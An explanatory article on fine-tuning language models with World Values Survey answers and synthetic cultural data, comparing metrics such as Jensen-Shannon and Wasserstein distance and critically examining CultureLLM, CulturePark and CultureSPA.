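# Fine-Tuning Language Models on Survey Answers and Cultural Data to Match a Culture's Values

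## What is a model trained on, and how is a match with a culture measured?

Cultural fine-tuning means further training a language model on a population's survey answers, or on text that represents its culture, so that the model's answers to questions about values come closer to that population's. Some researchers do this to build an assistant that suits people outside the countries whose text and feedback dominate ordinary training. Others want to simulate surveys, which are slow and expensive to run, by having a model predict how a population would answer.

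Without such training, models' answers tend to be closer to those of a few populations. In *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) put 2,556 multiple-choice questions from two international surveys to a chat model from the AI company Anthropic. Its answers came closest to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. When asked to choose between a good democracy and a strong economy, the model gave the economy a probability of 1.35%, while 41% of Americans, 49% of Turks and 83% of Russians chose it. In *Investigating Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, AlKhamissi, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2024) matched 303 Egyptian survey respondents with 303 Americans of the same sex, age, class, education and marital status. They then had GPT-3.5 and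 three open models of 13 billion parameters answer as each person. The models averaged 59 for the Americans and 47 for the Egyptians on a scale of 0 to 100 that gives partial credit for near misses.

### The World Values Survey

Most of the training data come from the World Values Survey (WVS), which the political scientist Ronald Inglehart and his team started in 1981. Its seventh wave ran from 2017 to 2022 and included 97,220 respondents in 66 countries and territories, according to GESIS's *Joint EVS/WVS 2017-2022 Dataset*. The target population is everyone aged 18 or over who lives in a private household, whatever their citizenship or language. National teams select respondents at random, using a probability sample. The WVS asks for an effective sample of 1,200 people in countries of more than two million, 1,000 in smaller ones, and at least 1,500 in large and varied countries such as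 China or Brazil. Interviewers mostly work face to face, though some countries, including the United States, used web questionnaires or the telephone. Each team must translate the questionnaire into every language that at least 15% of the population speaks.

The questionnaire has 259 questions with fixed answer options, not counting demographic items. *ACE-Align* (2026) uses 44 questions on social values and norms, 36 on trust and membership of organisations, 36 on political participation, 23 on ethics, 12 on religion and only 6 on economic values. Interviewers ask, for instance, how important God is in the respondent's life, on a scale from 1 to 10, or whether employers should prefer nationals to immigrants when jobs are scarce. The World Values Survey began an eighth wave in January 2024 and planned to run it until 2026. Models trained on wave 7 learn opinions that are now four to nine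 years old.

### Fine-tuning and LoRA

A language model gives a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Those probabilities depend on the model's weights, which are billions of numbers that the original training set. Fine-tuning continues the training on a small collection of pairs, each made of a prompt $x$ and a wanted answer $y$, and adjusts the weights so as to raise

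$$\sum_{(x,y)} \sum_{t} \log P(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

the log-probability of each token of the wanted answer, given the prompt and the tokens before it. If the prompt is a survey question with four lettered options and the wanted answer is "B", each training step makes "B" a little more probable after that prompt and after prompts like it.

Full fine-tuning changes every weight, so a developer who wants a version for each of fifty countries has to store fifty complete models. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed a cheaper method, low-rank adaptation. Most of a model's weights sit in large matrices. LoRA freezes such a matrix $W$ and trains only a correction to it:

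$$W' = W + BA.$$

If $W$ has $d$ rows and $k$ columns, then $B$ has $d$ rows and $r$ columns, and $A$ has $r$ rows and $k$ columns. The rank $r$ is much smaller than $d$ or $k$. $B$ starts at zero, so the model initially behaves exactly as it did before training. In practice, a fixed constant also multiplies $BA$. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix $W$, a common size in models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, has 16.8 million entries. At rank 8, $B$ and $A$ together have 65,536 entries, or 0.4% as many.

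The cultural literature calls the trained matrices $B$ and $A$ an adapter. With GPT-3, a model of 175 billion parameters, Hu and colleagues cut the file for one adapted version from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. A hundred versions, including the base model they share, then take up about 354 gigabytes instead of 35 terabytes, and an operator can swap one adapter for another on a running model. This is why LoRA appeals to people who want one model for many cultures. Training can also take very little data and computing. In *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models*, Czolgowski and Iyasele (2026) adapted models of 4 and 11 billion parameters with fewer than 1,200 training pairs, in under 15 minutes on a single graphics processor.

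### What counts as the right answer

Neither method specifies what the target answer should be when people in a population disagree. For example, *Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports Andorra's results for the WVS question "How interested would you say you are in politics?"

| Option | Share of Andorrans |
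|---|---|
| (A) Very interested | 15.16% |
| (B) Somewhat interested | 29.02% |
| (C) Not very interested | 28.31% |
| (D) Not at all interested | 27.51% |

The simplest target is the modal answer, which is the answer the largest group chose, here B. *Self-Pluralising Culture Alignment for Large Language Models* (2024) uses a majority vote to choose this answer for the key that a model is scored against. A training set built the same way contains only one answer for Andorra and omits the answers of the 71% of Andorrans who chose something else.

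A developer can instead train on the answers of individual respondents, as Zhang, Xu and Zhang (2026) do in *Aligned but Flattened* with 20 people from each country. Each persona prompt describes a respondent by country, region, sex, age, social class, education and marital status, and the target is the answer that person gave. The data now include disagreement, which the model can in principle learn, because the training objective above, summed over many respondents with the same description, is highest when the model's probabilities equal the shares of those respondents who chose each option. But 20 people is a small sample for learning these shares. Even in a simple random sample of 20, a share of 29% has a standard error of about ten percentage points, so B's lead over C and D in Andorra would be indistinguishable from sampling error.

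Cao and colleagues train a model to match the full distribution of survey answers. They take the probabilities that the model gives to "A", "B", "C" and "D" as the first token of its reply, rescale them to add up to one, and train with a loss that measures how far they are from the shares of respondents who chose each answer. This uses everything that the survey reports about the country as a whole, but the resulting models can only predict how a named population would split over a given question. That may be enough for simulating a survey. A developer of a chat assistant would still have to show that the training changes anything in ordinary conversation.

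### Four measures of a match

Researchers face the same choice when they score a model. For a question with $n$ options, let $P(k)$ be the share of the population that chose option $k$, and $Q(k)$ the probability the model assigns to it.

**Accuracy against the modal answer** is the share of the $N$ test questions on which the model's answer $\hat{y}_q$ is the population's most common one:

$$\text{Acc} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{q=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\left[\hat{y}_q = \arg\max_k P_q(k)\right].$$

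**Soft accuracy** compares the model's answer $\hat{y}$ with the answer $y$ of one respondent and gives credit for coming close. AlKhamissi and colleagues used it for the comparison of Egyptians and Americans, and Zhang and colleagues adopted it. For options in a natural order,

$$\text{SA}(\hat{y}, y) = 1 - \frac{|\hat{y} - y|}{n-1}.$$

When the answer options have no order, the score is 1 for the same answer and 0 for any other. Researchers then average these scores over respondents and questions.

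**1 − JSD** compares whole distributions. With $M = \frac{1}{2}(P+Q)$ as the midpoint between them, the Jensen-Shannon divergence is

$$\text{JSD}(P,Q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_k P(k)\log_2\frac{P(k)}{M(k)} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_k Q(k)\log_2\frac{Q(k)}{M(k)}.$$

The Jensen-Shannon divergence runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no option in common, so 1 − JSD is higher for a closer match. JSD stands for this divergence in *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?* (2024), but in *CultureBank* (2024) it stands for the Jensen-Shannon distance, which is the square root of the divergence. Durmus and colleagues also use the distance, while Cao and colleagues describe their own measure as the divergence and cite Durmus and colleagues as using it too. A divergence of 0.01 gives a score of 0.99 if JSD means the divergence and 0.90 if it means the distance,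 so "1 − JSD" figures from different studies can't be safely compared without checking the formula.

**Normalised Wasserstein distance** takes the order of the options into account. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, chose the Wasserstein distance because most survey answers run along a scale. It measures how much probability one has to move, and how far, to turn one distribution into the other. If $F_P(k)$ is the share of the population that chose option $k$ or an earlier one, and $F_Q(k)$ is the same sum for the model, then

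$$\hat{W}(P,Q) = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{k=1}^{n-1}\left|F_P(k) - F_Q(k)\right|.$$

Here 0 is a perfect match and 1 is the worst possible. Suppose that everyone in a country is very interested in politics. A model that always answers "somewhat interested" has a distance of 0.333, and one that always answers "not at all interested" has a distance of 1. The Jensen-Shannon divergence is 1 in both cases. Refusals can't be ranked among the other answers, so Santurkar and colleagues leave them out of the calculation.

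### The four measures in Andorra

Adding up the Andorran shares from A onwards gives 0.1516, 0.4418 and 0.7249 (and then 1). A model that answers B every time has the running totals 0, 1 and 1. Its distance from the population is

$$\frac{|0.1516-0| + |0.4418-1| + |0.7249-1|}{3} = \frac{0.1516+0.5582+0.2751}{3} = 0.328.$$

A model that spreads its probability evenly over the four options has the running totals 0.25, 0.50 and 0.75:

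$$\frac{|0.1516-0.25| + |0.4418-0.50| + |0.7249-0.75|}{3} = \frac{0.0984+0.0582+0.0251}{3} = 0.061.$$

The other measures, worked out from the same shares, look like this:

| Measure | Always B | Uniform guess |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy against the modal answer | 1.000 | 0.250 |
| Average soft accuracy against individual Andorrans | 0.672 | 0.596 |
| 1 − Jensen-Shannon divergence | 0.496 | 0.989 |
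| 1 − Jensen-Shannon distance | 0.290 | 0.895 |
| Normalised Wasserstein distance (lower is closer) | 0.328 | 0.061 |

Accuracy and soft accuracy rank the constant B higher, because a single guess scores best when it is close to most of the answers, whereas the distribution measures favor the uniform guess. Neither model is good, since the constant B ignores the answers of most Andorrans and the uniform guess contains no information about Andorra. The uniform guess still has a 1 − JSD of 0.989 because Andorrans happen to split almost evenly. A high 1 − JSD therefore means little unless it is compared with the score of an uninformed guess on the same questions.

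Results also depend on how researchers obtain $Q$. Cao and colleagues read it from the first-token probabilities. Czolgowski and Iyasele ask the model the same question 100 times for each persona and count the answers. They cite earlier work by Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto, who found that models came closer to human distributions when asked to state the percentages than when researchers used either of these methods. Meister and colleagues also found that a model able to describe a group's opinions often failed to reproduce them in its individual answers.

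Each of the four measures treats questions one at a time. But a real respondent's view on one question helps to predict their view on another, so a model could match the national distribution on every question and still combine opinions in ways that few people do. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (2026) proposes a further measure for this. It calculates the correlations between answers to different questions, first across respondents and then across repeated runs of the model, and takes the difference between the two tables of correlations.

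### The baseline that training has to beat

Anyone can ask a model to answer as a person from a given country, without fine-tuning it. Durmus and colleagues put the question "How would someone from [country X] respond to this question?" before each survey item, and Cao and colleagues use nearly the same wording for their baseline without fine-tuning. This prompt moves the model's answers toward the country's, but it can move them too far. When Durmus and colleagues asked whether sex between unmarried adults is morally acceptable, the model gave "morally unacceptable" a probability of 0.8% without a country prompt and 73.9% with Russia in the prompt. About 31% of Russians had given that answer.

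Tests of newer models give a better idea of how high this baseline is now. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues, July 2026) tested four models (Qwen3-235B, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6) on 101 questions derived from the WVS, in seven languages and for thirteen countries. It compared four prompts: the question alone in the country's language, the question after "I am from [country]", an instruction to answer as if from the country, and a request to predict how someone from the country would answer. The paper measures the gap between the model's answer and the national distribution, using normalised Wasserstein distance for ordered options and total variation distance (half the sum of the differences in shares) for unordered ones. The table shows how much each prompt narrowed the gap, compared with the model's answer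 to the plain English question. A negative number means the gap grew.

| Model | Language only | "I am from…" | Answer as if from… | Predict someone from… | Gap left after prediction prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −0.005 | 0.007 | 0.031 | 0.073 | 0.270 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.010 | 0.018 | 0.019 | 0.019 | 0.293 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.012 | 0.038 | 0.059 | 0.075 | 0.291 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.034 | −0.007 | 0.020 | 0.034 | 0.283 |

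Asking for a prediction works better than asking for role play in every model except Claude Sonnet 4.6, where the two work equally well. The largest improvements, for GPT-5.4 and Gemini, close about a fifth of the original gap. Gemini's figure is based on fewer answers, because it gave usable answers to only 79% of the questions under the prediction prompt, compared with 97% for GPT-5.4.

The remaining gaps look large partly because the prompts allow only one option, and a single answer cannot match a divided population. On the Andorran question, the best single answer is C, which is still 0.29 from the population's answers. A fine-tuned model that outputs a probability for every option does not have this limit, so a fair comparison has to read the untrained model's answers in the same way as the trained model's.

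Prompting helps with a fairly consistent set of countries and topics. Wedgwood and colleagues found the largest gains for countries such as Jordan, Egypt, India and China, and especially for questions about religion. The match improved little for Great Britain, Canada and the United States, and with Qwen3-235B the prediction prompt made it slightly worse for all three. Questions about democracy and trust in institutions remained difficult. Models built for a particular language did no better. On the three Arabic-speaking countries, the prediction prompt narrowed GPT-5.4's gap by 0.114 but widened the gap for Jais-2-8B-Chat, an Arabic-centred model, by 0.022. Most cultural training studies use models of about 8 billion parameters, so a trained model that outperforms the same model with a country prompt may not outperform a larger model with a good prompt.

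A stronger baseline also needs no training. In *Self-Alignment*, Choenni and Shutova (2025) added to the prompt the five other WVS questions worded most like the test question, each with the target country's majority answer. They reduced every question to two options and counted how often a model gave the majority's answer. For Llama3-8B, in English and with the United States as the target, 117 of 237 questions left room for improvement, and the five examples raised the share of majority answers on 73% of those. CommandR, a multilingual model with 35 billion parameters, improved on 65%. Because this method uses the same survey data that a developer would use for fine-tuning, comparing against it is a closer test of whether changing the weights adds anything.

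## How can fifty survey questions be turned into a training set?

With one answer per question for each country, even the whole WVS questionnaire yields fewer than three hundred training pairs per country. In *CultureLLM*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2024) enlarged a much smaller set by rewording the questions and keeping the answers the same. They used GPT-4 to produce 500 variants of 50 WVS questions, then fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on the result for each of nine cultures, at about $6 per model. Later researchers built on this method, and some re-examined it on newer models.

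Language models may answer the same question differently when its wording changes. The method therefore trains a model on many wordings of each question, all paired with the same answer, which should teach it to give that answer however the question is worded.

### Choosing the questions and answers

Li and colleagues picked the 50 questions by hand, aiming to cover seven topics (social values, migration, security, science and technology, religion, ethics, and politics) with questions that a language model could answer clearly. Only two of the questions are about religion. Some are not about values. Seven ask how often things like robberies, street fights or drug sales happen in the respondent's neighbourhood, so a Mexican's answer about robberies mainly describes the neighbourhood. Nine ask how elections work in the respondent's country, for example whether officials count votes fairly.

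Each culture $d$ then gets its own dataset

$$D_d = \{(x_j, y_j^d)\}_{j=1}^{50},$$

in which the question $x_j$ is the same for everyone and the answer $y_j^d$ depends on the culture. On whether men make better political leaders than women, the target is "Disagree" for the English-language model, which stands for the United States, and "Strongly agree" for the Arabic one.

The nine cultures are defined by language: Arabic, Bengali, Chinese, English, German, Korean, Portuguese, Spanish and Turkish. Where several countries share a language, Li and colleagues average the answers from a few of them, using Jordan and Iraq for Arabic and Mexico and Argentina for Spanish. The first version of *CultureLLM* lists this choice of countries as a possible source of bias. Averaging can also misrepresent a divided population, because the average can fall on an option that isn't the most popular. In the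 Andorran question about interest in politics, with the options numbered from 1 to 4, the average answer is 2.68. That rounds to "not very interested", although the most common answer was "somewhat interested".

### From one question to ten more

One of the 50 items is the statement "One of my main goals in life has been to make my parents ...". It goes through these steps:

1. Li and colleagues rewrite it as a question with four numbered options, from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree", and an instruction to choose only one.
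2. GPT-4 writes sentences with a different structure and the same meaning. One is "Making my parents dignified has always been one of my primary objectives in life". In another, the speaker's "central life goal" is to bring "vanity" to their parents.
3. BERT, an older and much smaller language model, turns the original and each new sentence into a list of numbers called an embedding. A filter keeps a sentence only if its embedding is close enough to the original's. Five sentences per item go on to the next step.
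4. A language-processing program finds the nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs that a synonym could replace, and turns each sentence into a template. The "vanity" sentence becomes "The [x] to bring [x] to my parents", followed by "has been a [x] life [x] of mine".
5. GPT-4 suggests synonyms that suit the context, and the program puts some of them into the gaps at random. After a second pass through the filter, each template yields two sentences. One sentence from this template has "pride" in the second gap, while another is about "the hope to bring vanity" to one's parents.
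6. Every new sentence gets the answer that the culture gave to the original question.

Fifty items with five templates each and two sentences per template make 500 new questions, or 550 with the originals. The filter measures closeness by the cosine similarity between the embedding $z$ of the original and the embedding $z'$ of the new sentence, and requires

$$\cos(z, z') = \frac{z \cdot z'}{\lVert z \rVert \, \lVert z' \rVert} > 0.8.$$

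The "vanity" sentences passed this test, even though bringing one's parents vanity means making them conceited, not proud. A person could strongly agree with the original statement and disagree with the reworded one, but the training pair keeps the answer to the original. The sentences probably passed because the filter compares whole sentences. "Vanity" and "pride" appear in similar contexts, and the words around them barely change. Embeddings taken directly from BERT also tend to be close together even for unrelated sentences, so a threshold of 0.8 may be lenient.

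Li and colleagues checked the paraphrases with 50 people aged 22 to 26 who had studied English. Each rated 100 pairs of original and generated sentences from 1 (different ideas) to 5 (the same information in different words). Their ratings averaged 4.60, compared with 4.99 from GPT-4 and 4.93 from Gemini Pro. The paper reports semantic similarity above 96.5%, which fits the average of all three ratings (4.84 out of 5, or 96.8%). The human ratings alone come to 92%, and GPT-4 was grading paraphrases it had helped to write. Most of the generated sentences are probably fine, but these averages don't show how many changed the original meaning as much as the one about vanity did. Nobody asked people in Jordan or Korea the reworded questions to see whether they would still give the same answers.

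### The main tests

After training, one would expect a comparison with survey respondents, on WVS questions that the model had not seen. The main tests in *CultureLLM* are of another kind. They consist of 59 existing datasets, with 68,607 samples in total, in which a model has to classify a piece of text, usually a social media post. Counting the datasets by task gives this table:

| Task | Datasets |
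|---|---|
| Offensive language | 19 |
| Hate speech | 16 |
| Abusive language | 7 |
| Bias | 6 |
| Spam | 3 |
| Threats | 2 |
| Toxicity | 2 |
| Stance | 2 |
| Vulgarity | 1 |
| Aggressiveness | 1 |

In the typical prompt, the model must reply "OFF" if a sentence is offensive and "NOT_OFF" if it isn't, without explanation. Only one dataset, the Chinese benchmark CValues, is designed to measure values, and it covers the safety and responsibility of language models. Li and colleagues label the main results "Content moderation tasks" on their conference slides.

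For all datasets except CValues, the score is macro F1. For one label, let $P$ be the share of the posts given that label that deserve it, and $R$ the share of the posts deserving it that received it. Then

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R},$$

and macro F1 is the average over the labels, so that a rare label counts as much as a common one.

The culture-specific models beat GPT-3.5 by 8.1% and Gemini Pro by 9.5%, and performed about as well as GPT-4. CultureLLM-One, a single model for all nine cultures, gained a little over 4%. These percentages appear to be points of F1. In an extra experiment with Greek, Li and colleagues report a gain of 5.6%, with scores rising from 0.477 to 0.520 on one dataset and from 0.377 to 0.446 on another. Among the nine cultures, the models did best on English, Chinese and Spanish and showed no clear improvement on Korean.

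The fine-tuned models also beat GPT-3.5 by 7.94% when its prompt included retrieved text, but that was a weak baseline. The retrieved text was a Wikipedia passage about each culture, mostly on history, religion and the arts. The passage for Spanish described Spain, although the survey answers came from Mexico and Argentina, and the passage for Portuguese described Portugal, although the test posts came from Brazil. None of the baselines put survey answers into the prompt, as Choenni and Shutova later did.

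The gain was much smaller when Li and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-70b-chat, an open model, using LoRA at rank 64. They report it as 2.17%, but their scores by culture average 0.391 before training and 0.409 after, a difference of 1.8 points. The score rose most for Chinese culture (3.2 points) and least for Turkish culture (0.4).

Llama-2-70b-chat averaged a macro F1 of 0.386 on the Turkish tests before training and 0.390 after. Both averages are very low for tasks that nearly all have two possible answers. In one of the Turkish collections, for example, 19% of the tweets are offensive. A program that tossed a coin for each tweet would score about 0.45 on it, and so would a program that never called anything offensive. The model's scores suggest that it was choosing one label far too often or failing to give a usable label, and a small improvement from there needn't involve any knowledge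 of Turkey.

### How much do the paraphrases add?

When Li and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 on the 50 original questions alone, it improved on some tasks and got worse on others, including the Korean ones. Adding GPT-4's rephrased sentences helped on most tasks, and adding the synonym step helped further. Performance on most tasks rose as they increased the number of generated samples from 0 to 100 to 500, then fell on every task at 1,000. They tested only these four sizes, so the best number could lie anywhere between 100 and 1,000.

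Their explanation is that 500 samples are enough for GPT-3.5 to absorb the original questions, and that more lead to overfitting. As evidence they measure the variety of the generated questions by their "diversity gain", the average distance from each of the $M$ new samples to the nearest original one:

$$d_{\text{gain}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} \min_j \lVert f(x_i) - f(x_j) \rVert.$$

Here $f$ is an embedding from OpenAI, $x_i$ is a new sample and $x_j$ an original one. Both the gain and performance were highest at 500 samples. But the measure increases with any distance from the original, even when a paraphrase adds distance by changing the meaning.

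The 500 new questions reuse the original 50 answers, so they add no new opinions. They may have helped, as the authors believe, by teaching the model to give the same answers when the questions are reworded. But they also made the training set eleven times as large, which gave the model far more practice at replying with a single option. Training on the 50 original questions repeated eleven times would have separated the two effects, but the ablations do not include that run.

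GPT-3.5 did better after training on the English questions than on versions translated into the local language, even though most of the test posts were not in English. Li and colleagues attribute this to GPT-3.5's greater ability in English, which is plausible for a model from 2023. However, they describe the WVS as being all in English, although the national survey teams asked respondents the questions in their own languages. The experiment therefore compared English with translations made for the training set, and did not test the wording that Turkish or Korean respondents heard.

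### Open-ended questions

A second test comes closer to the subject of the survey. GPT-4 wrote 65 open-ended questions on the seven WVS topics, GPT-3.5 and the fine-tuned model both answered them, and Gemini Pro chose the answer that was "more socially aligned" with the country's culture. If $s$ is the number of times that Gemini Pro preferred a model, then

$$\text{WinRate} = \frac{s_{\text{CultureLLM}} - s_{\text{GPT-3.5}}}{65}.$$

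A win rate of 0 is a draw, and a negative one means that the untrained model won.

| Culture | Win rate | Wins minus losses |
|---|---|---|
| Korean | 0.615 | 40 |
| Portuguese | 0.569 | 37 |
| English | 0.492 | 32 |
| German | 0.462 | 30 |
| Bengali | 0.369 | 24 |
| Arabic | 0.215 | 14 |
| Chinese | 0.215 | 14 |
| Spanish | 0.215 | 14 |
| Turkish | −0.062 | −4 |

The fine-tuned model won in eight of the nine cultures. With only 65 questions, a judge that picked at random would produce win rates with a standard deviation of 0.124. Five of the wins are too large to attribute to chance. The wins for Arabic, Chinese and Spanish are 1.7 standard deviations above zero, which is weak evidence at best, and the Turkish loss could easily be chance.

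Korean comes first here, which is odd because it was the culture with no clear improvement on the classification tests. Chinese and Spanish, two of the three best cultures on those tests, are near the bottom. If both tests measured how well a model had absorbed a culture's values, their rankings would probably agree more closely. Gemini Pro is also a questionable judge of what suits Korean or Bengali culture, since *CultureLLM* itself argues that such models lean towards Western views. No one from the nine cultures rated the answers.

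### Did the models learn cultural values?

Li and colleagues describe a difference in style that could explain much of the improvement. GPT-3.5 often discussed several sides of a question, called for respect and kindness, or replied that it could not judge a sentence without context, while the fine-tuned models usually gave a clear opinion. Li and colleagues attribute this to the models having learned the opinions of a specific culture. But every one of the 550 training pairs also trains the model to pick one option and stop. A model that has learned this will do better on a test that requires "OFF" or "NOT_OFF", whichever country's answers it was trained on. It may also look better to a judge who has to pick the answer that fits a culture more closely.

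The spam tests make this explanation more likely, because views about parents, immigrants or elections should be of little use for recognising a junk text message. The paper compares the Chinese CultureLLM with Taiwan-LLM, a model built for Chinese as used in Taiwan, on two Chinese datasets, one for bias and one for spam. CultureLLM averaged 0.547 and Taiwan-LLM averaged 0.394. Their bias scores were fairly close, at 0.487 and 0.446, but their spam scores were 0.606 and 0.341, so nearly nine tenths of the gap in the average comes from spam. Li and colleagues take the comparison as evidence of a "superior ability to understand cultural subtleties", but the two models also have different base models.

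They justify using a values survey by attitude-behaviour consistency, the idea that people's opinions agree with what they do. The chapter they cite, by the psychologists Russell Fazio and Mark Zanna, makes the narrower claim that attitudes predict behaviour better when people have formed them through direct experience. The theory is also about people, not language models. Even if Jordanians' views on women in politics predicted which posts they find offensive, GPT-3.5 would still have to connect the two after being fine-tuned only on the views.

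*Cultural Compass* (2023) gives some independent support for a link between values and offence. It found that surveys of cultural values help to predict how well offensive-language detection transfers from one culture to another. This makes content moderation a reasonable place to look for cultural differences, but training on the survey answers may not teach a model where those differences lie. *Mind the Gap in Cultural Alignment* (2026) makes a related criticism, that most synthetic cultural data imitates general cultural knowledge and leaves a gap when developers apply the model to a particular task.

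*CultureLLM* also checks whether the gains are related to the survey questions, and the main text concludes from this that the improvement "does not come from the seed data in WVS". The check only lists reasons why the survey might be relevant to each task, even suggesting that attitudes to privacy could inform spam filters, and gives no correlation or other statistic. The list also undermines the conclusion, because survey data that are relevant should account for part of the improvement. If the data are not relevant, the improvement is no evidence that the models learned a culture's values.

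The labels in the test sets also may not represent the culture in question. At least one of the six "Korean" datasets consists of English posts from Reddit. Two of the five German datasets contain the same 469 posts, labelled by different experts, so no model can match both labels where the experts disagree. Such problems are common. Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026), in *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, found that most safety datasets give no geo-cultural information.

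Two 2023 papers offer better material for a test. *Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations* introduced a dataset of English posts annotated by people from several cultures. For *Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness*, 4,309 people in 21 countries rated how offensive a set of texts was and filled in a questionnaire about their moral values. Researchers could use data like these to check whether training a model on a country's survey answers moves it towards that country's ratings and away from another's. The 59 datasets don't allow this because they contain different posts for each culture.

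One result suggests that the content of the answers matters. CultureLLM-One was trained on the same task of choosing an option but gained only about half as much as the culture-specific models, though contradictory answers to the same question may have made its training harder. A more direct test would be to train GPT-3.5 on the same 550 questions with another culture's answers, or with the answers shuffled. If the Arabic scores rose as much after training on Korean answers, Arab values would not explain the improvement.

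## Can language models write the cultural training data themselves?

*CultureLLM* reworded survey questions, which added no opinions beyond the original 50 answers. Other researchers have language models write new material, such as discussions, survey questions or everyday scenes, or have one model grade another's replies. This is cheap and can cover subjects missing from surveys. But a model that writes an Iraqi's opinions can only use what it has learned about Iraq, unless someone gives it real answers.

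### Two characters discuss a survey question

In *CulturePark*, Li, Teney and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 play both sides of conversations between an American character, Lily, and a character from one of eight cultures (Arabic, Bengali, Chinese, German, Korean, Portuguese, Spanish or Turkish). The conversations start from 4,100 survey questions and their answers from the WVS and the Pew Research Center's Global Attitudes surveys.

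1. The prompt contains a question and the answer that the second character's culture gave in the survey. It tells both characters to keep to the views of their cultures.
2. The characters exchange opinions and reasons over several turns. Follow-up prompts ask, for instance, whether anything else in the culture is related to the topic.
3. GPT-4 extracts the second character's opinions and compares each with the survey answer. Irrelevant opinions drop out, and contradictory ones stay only if a rewritten version agrees with the survey.
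4. A program groups similar opinions and keeps one from each group.

This produces 41,000 training pairs. For the statement about making one's parents proud, one Arabic pair has the answer "Strongly agree" and the reason that "pleasing parents and elders is a sign of respect and love". Another has the same answer but equates the parents' happiness with the speaker's own success. The answers come from the survey, but GPT-3.5 wrote the reasons, which can't be checked against the survey because it records only the option each respondent chose.

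Supplying the real answer in the first step matters. Without it, an Arab character called Abdul contradicted Arab respondents, who strongly agreed that children suffer when their mother works for pay.

Li and colleagues fine-tuned a separate GPT-3.5 model for each culture and tested the models mainly on content moderation, as *CultureLLM* had done. The table shows F1 scores for four cultures after the researchers added each part of the filtering.

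| Culture | GPT-3.5 | Trained on extracted opinions | With check against survey answer | With similar opinions removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 0.370 | 0.451 | 0.486 | 0.514 |
| Bengali | 0.542 | 0.622 | 0.635 | 0.644 |
| Chinese | 0.448 | 0.636 | 0.678 | 0.692 |
| Portuguese | 0.593 | 0.594 | 0.604 | 0.603 |

The gains are large for three of the four, but they have the same weakness as *CultureLLM*'s. On the two Chinese datasets, CulturePark's model scored 0.530 for detecting bias and 0.854 for detecting spam, compared with 0.487 and 0.606 for CultureLLM. About 85% of its lead comes from detecting spam. Li and colleagues also adjusted the number of passes through the training data for each culture to improve performance, ending with twelve for Arabic and two for Korean. If they judged performance on the test sets, the scores are somewhat too high.

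Two other tests come closer to measuring values. In the first, the fine-tuned models beat GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on a 24-question survey by the social psychologist Geert Hofstede, which scores countries on six dimensions such as individualism and acceptance of hierarchy. In the second, 24 people learned about a culture by talking to either a fine-tuned model or GPT-4, then took the same survey as an exam. Their answers were on average 176 points from Hofstede's scores after using the fine-tuned models and 216 after using GPT-4. But only two people used each model for each culture, and the outline for their conversations covered many of the exam's topics.

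### A model answers with and without a country

*CulturePark* needs a survey answer for every conversation it starts, but CultureSPA, the method in *Self-Pluralising Culture Alignment for Large Language Models*, needs none. The CultureSPA paper uses Llama-3-8B and covers 18 countries on five continents.

1. The model sees five example questions on one of 13 WVS topics, three from the survey and two that it wrote earlier, and writes a new one. After the team removed duplicates and badly formatted items, 12,847 questions remained.
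2. The model answers each question once according to "your own value system", and then 18 more times as a person with the cultural background of each country.
3. The team keeps a question for a country only if naming the country changed the answer. This left 62,127 pairs, or 27% of the total.
4. The team trains an adapter on these pairs, with the country named in the prompt.

One generated question asks how willing people are to learn about the customs of someone from a different culture. If the model chooses "somewhat willing" by default and "very willing" when answering as a Kenyan, then "very willing" becomes the Kenyan training answer. If both answers are the same, Kenya gets no training pair from this question. Some questions are muddled, such as one that asks how important it is to the respondent that new technology at work should *increase* income inequality. GPT-4o judged 88.5% of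 a sample of 260 questions to be well formed and on topic.

The team scored the model against each country's majority answers. If $a_i$ is the majority answer to question $i$ and $r_i$ is the model's, the score is

$$S = 100\left(1 - \frac{\sqrt{\sum_i (a_i - r_i)^2}}{d_{\max}}\right),$$

where $d_{\max}$ is the largest distance possible. Llama-3-8B averaged 62.29 with no country in the prompt. The table compares the trained and untrained models under three prompts that name one.

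| Prompt | Untrained | CultureSPA |
|---|---|---|
| Country named | 66.22 | 67.29 |
| Country named, with a request to compare it with similar and different cultures | 67.50 | 67.77 |
| Country named, with five real survey answers | 67.33 | 68.45 |

Naming the country in the prompt adds 3.9 points, and training adds only 1.1 more. A second version of the training data, made by having the model compare cultures before answering, brought the score under the plain country prompt to 68.01. But adding the same request to the test prompt raised the untrained model's score to 67.50, so a longer prompt can replace much of this training. Mistral-7B gained more, from 61.7 to 65.6.

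The basic CultureSPA data and the filter contain no survey answers, which the team uses only for scoring and for the examples in the third prompt. The WVS questions serve as examples for writing new ones and appear again in the test, but the score was almost the same (67.28) when the team started from a single WVS question per topic. The version that compares cultures may contain a little survey information, because its prompt lists Ukraine, Ethiopia and Nigeria as the cultures most similar to Kenya's, a combination that looks more like it was calculated from survey data than guessed.

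### Characters act out everyday situations

CulturePark and CultureSPA both train a model to answer something like a survey question. Liu, Korhonen and Gurevych (2025), in *Cultural Learning-Based Culture Adaptation of Language Models*, used no questionnaires in training. Their method, CLCA, draws on the psychology of how people learn a culture, which they do by imitating others, being taught and working out what others intend.

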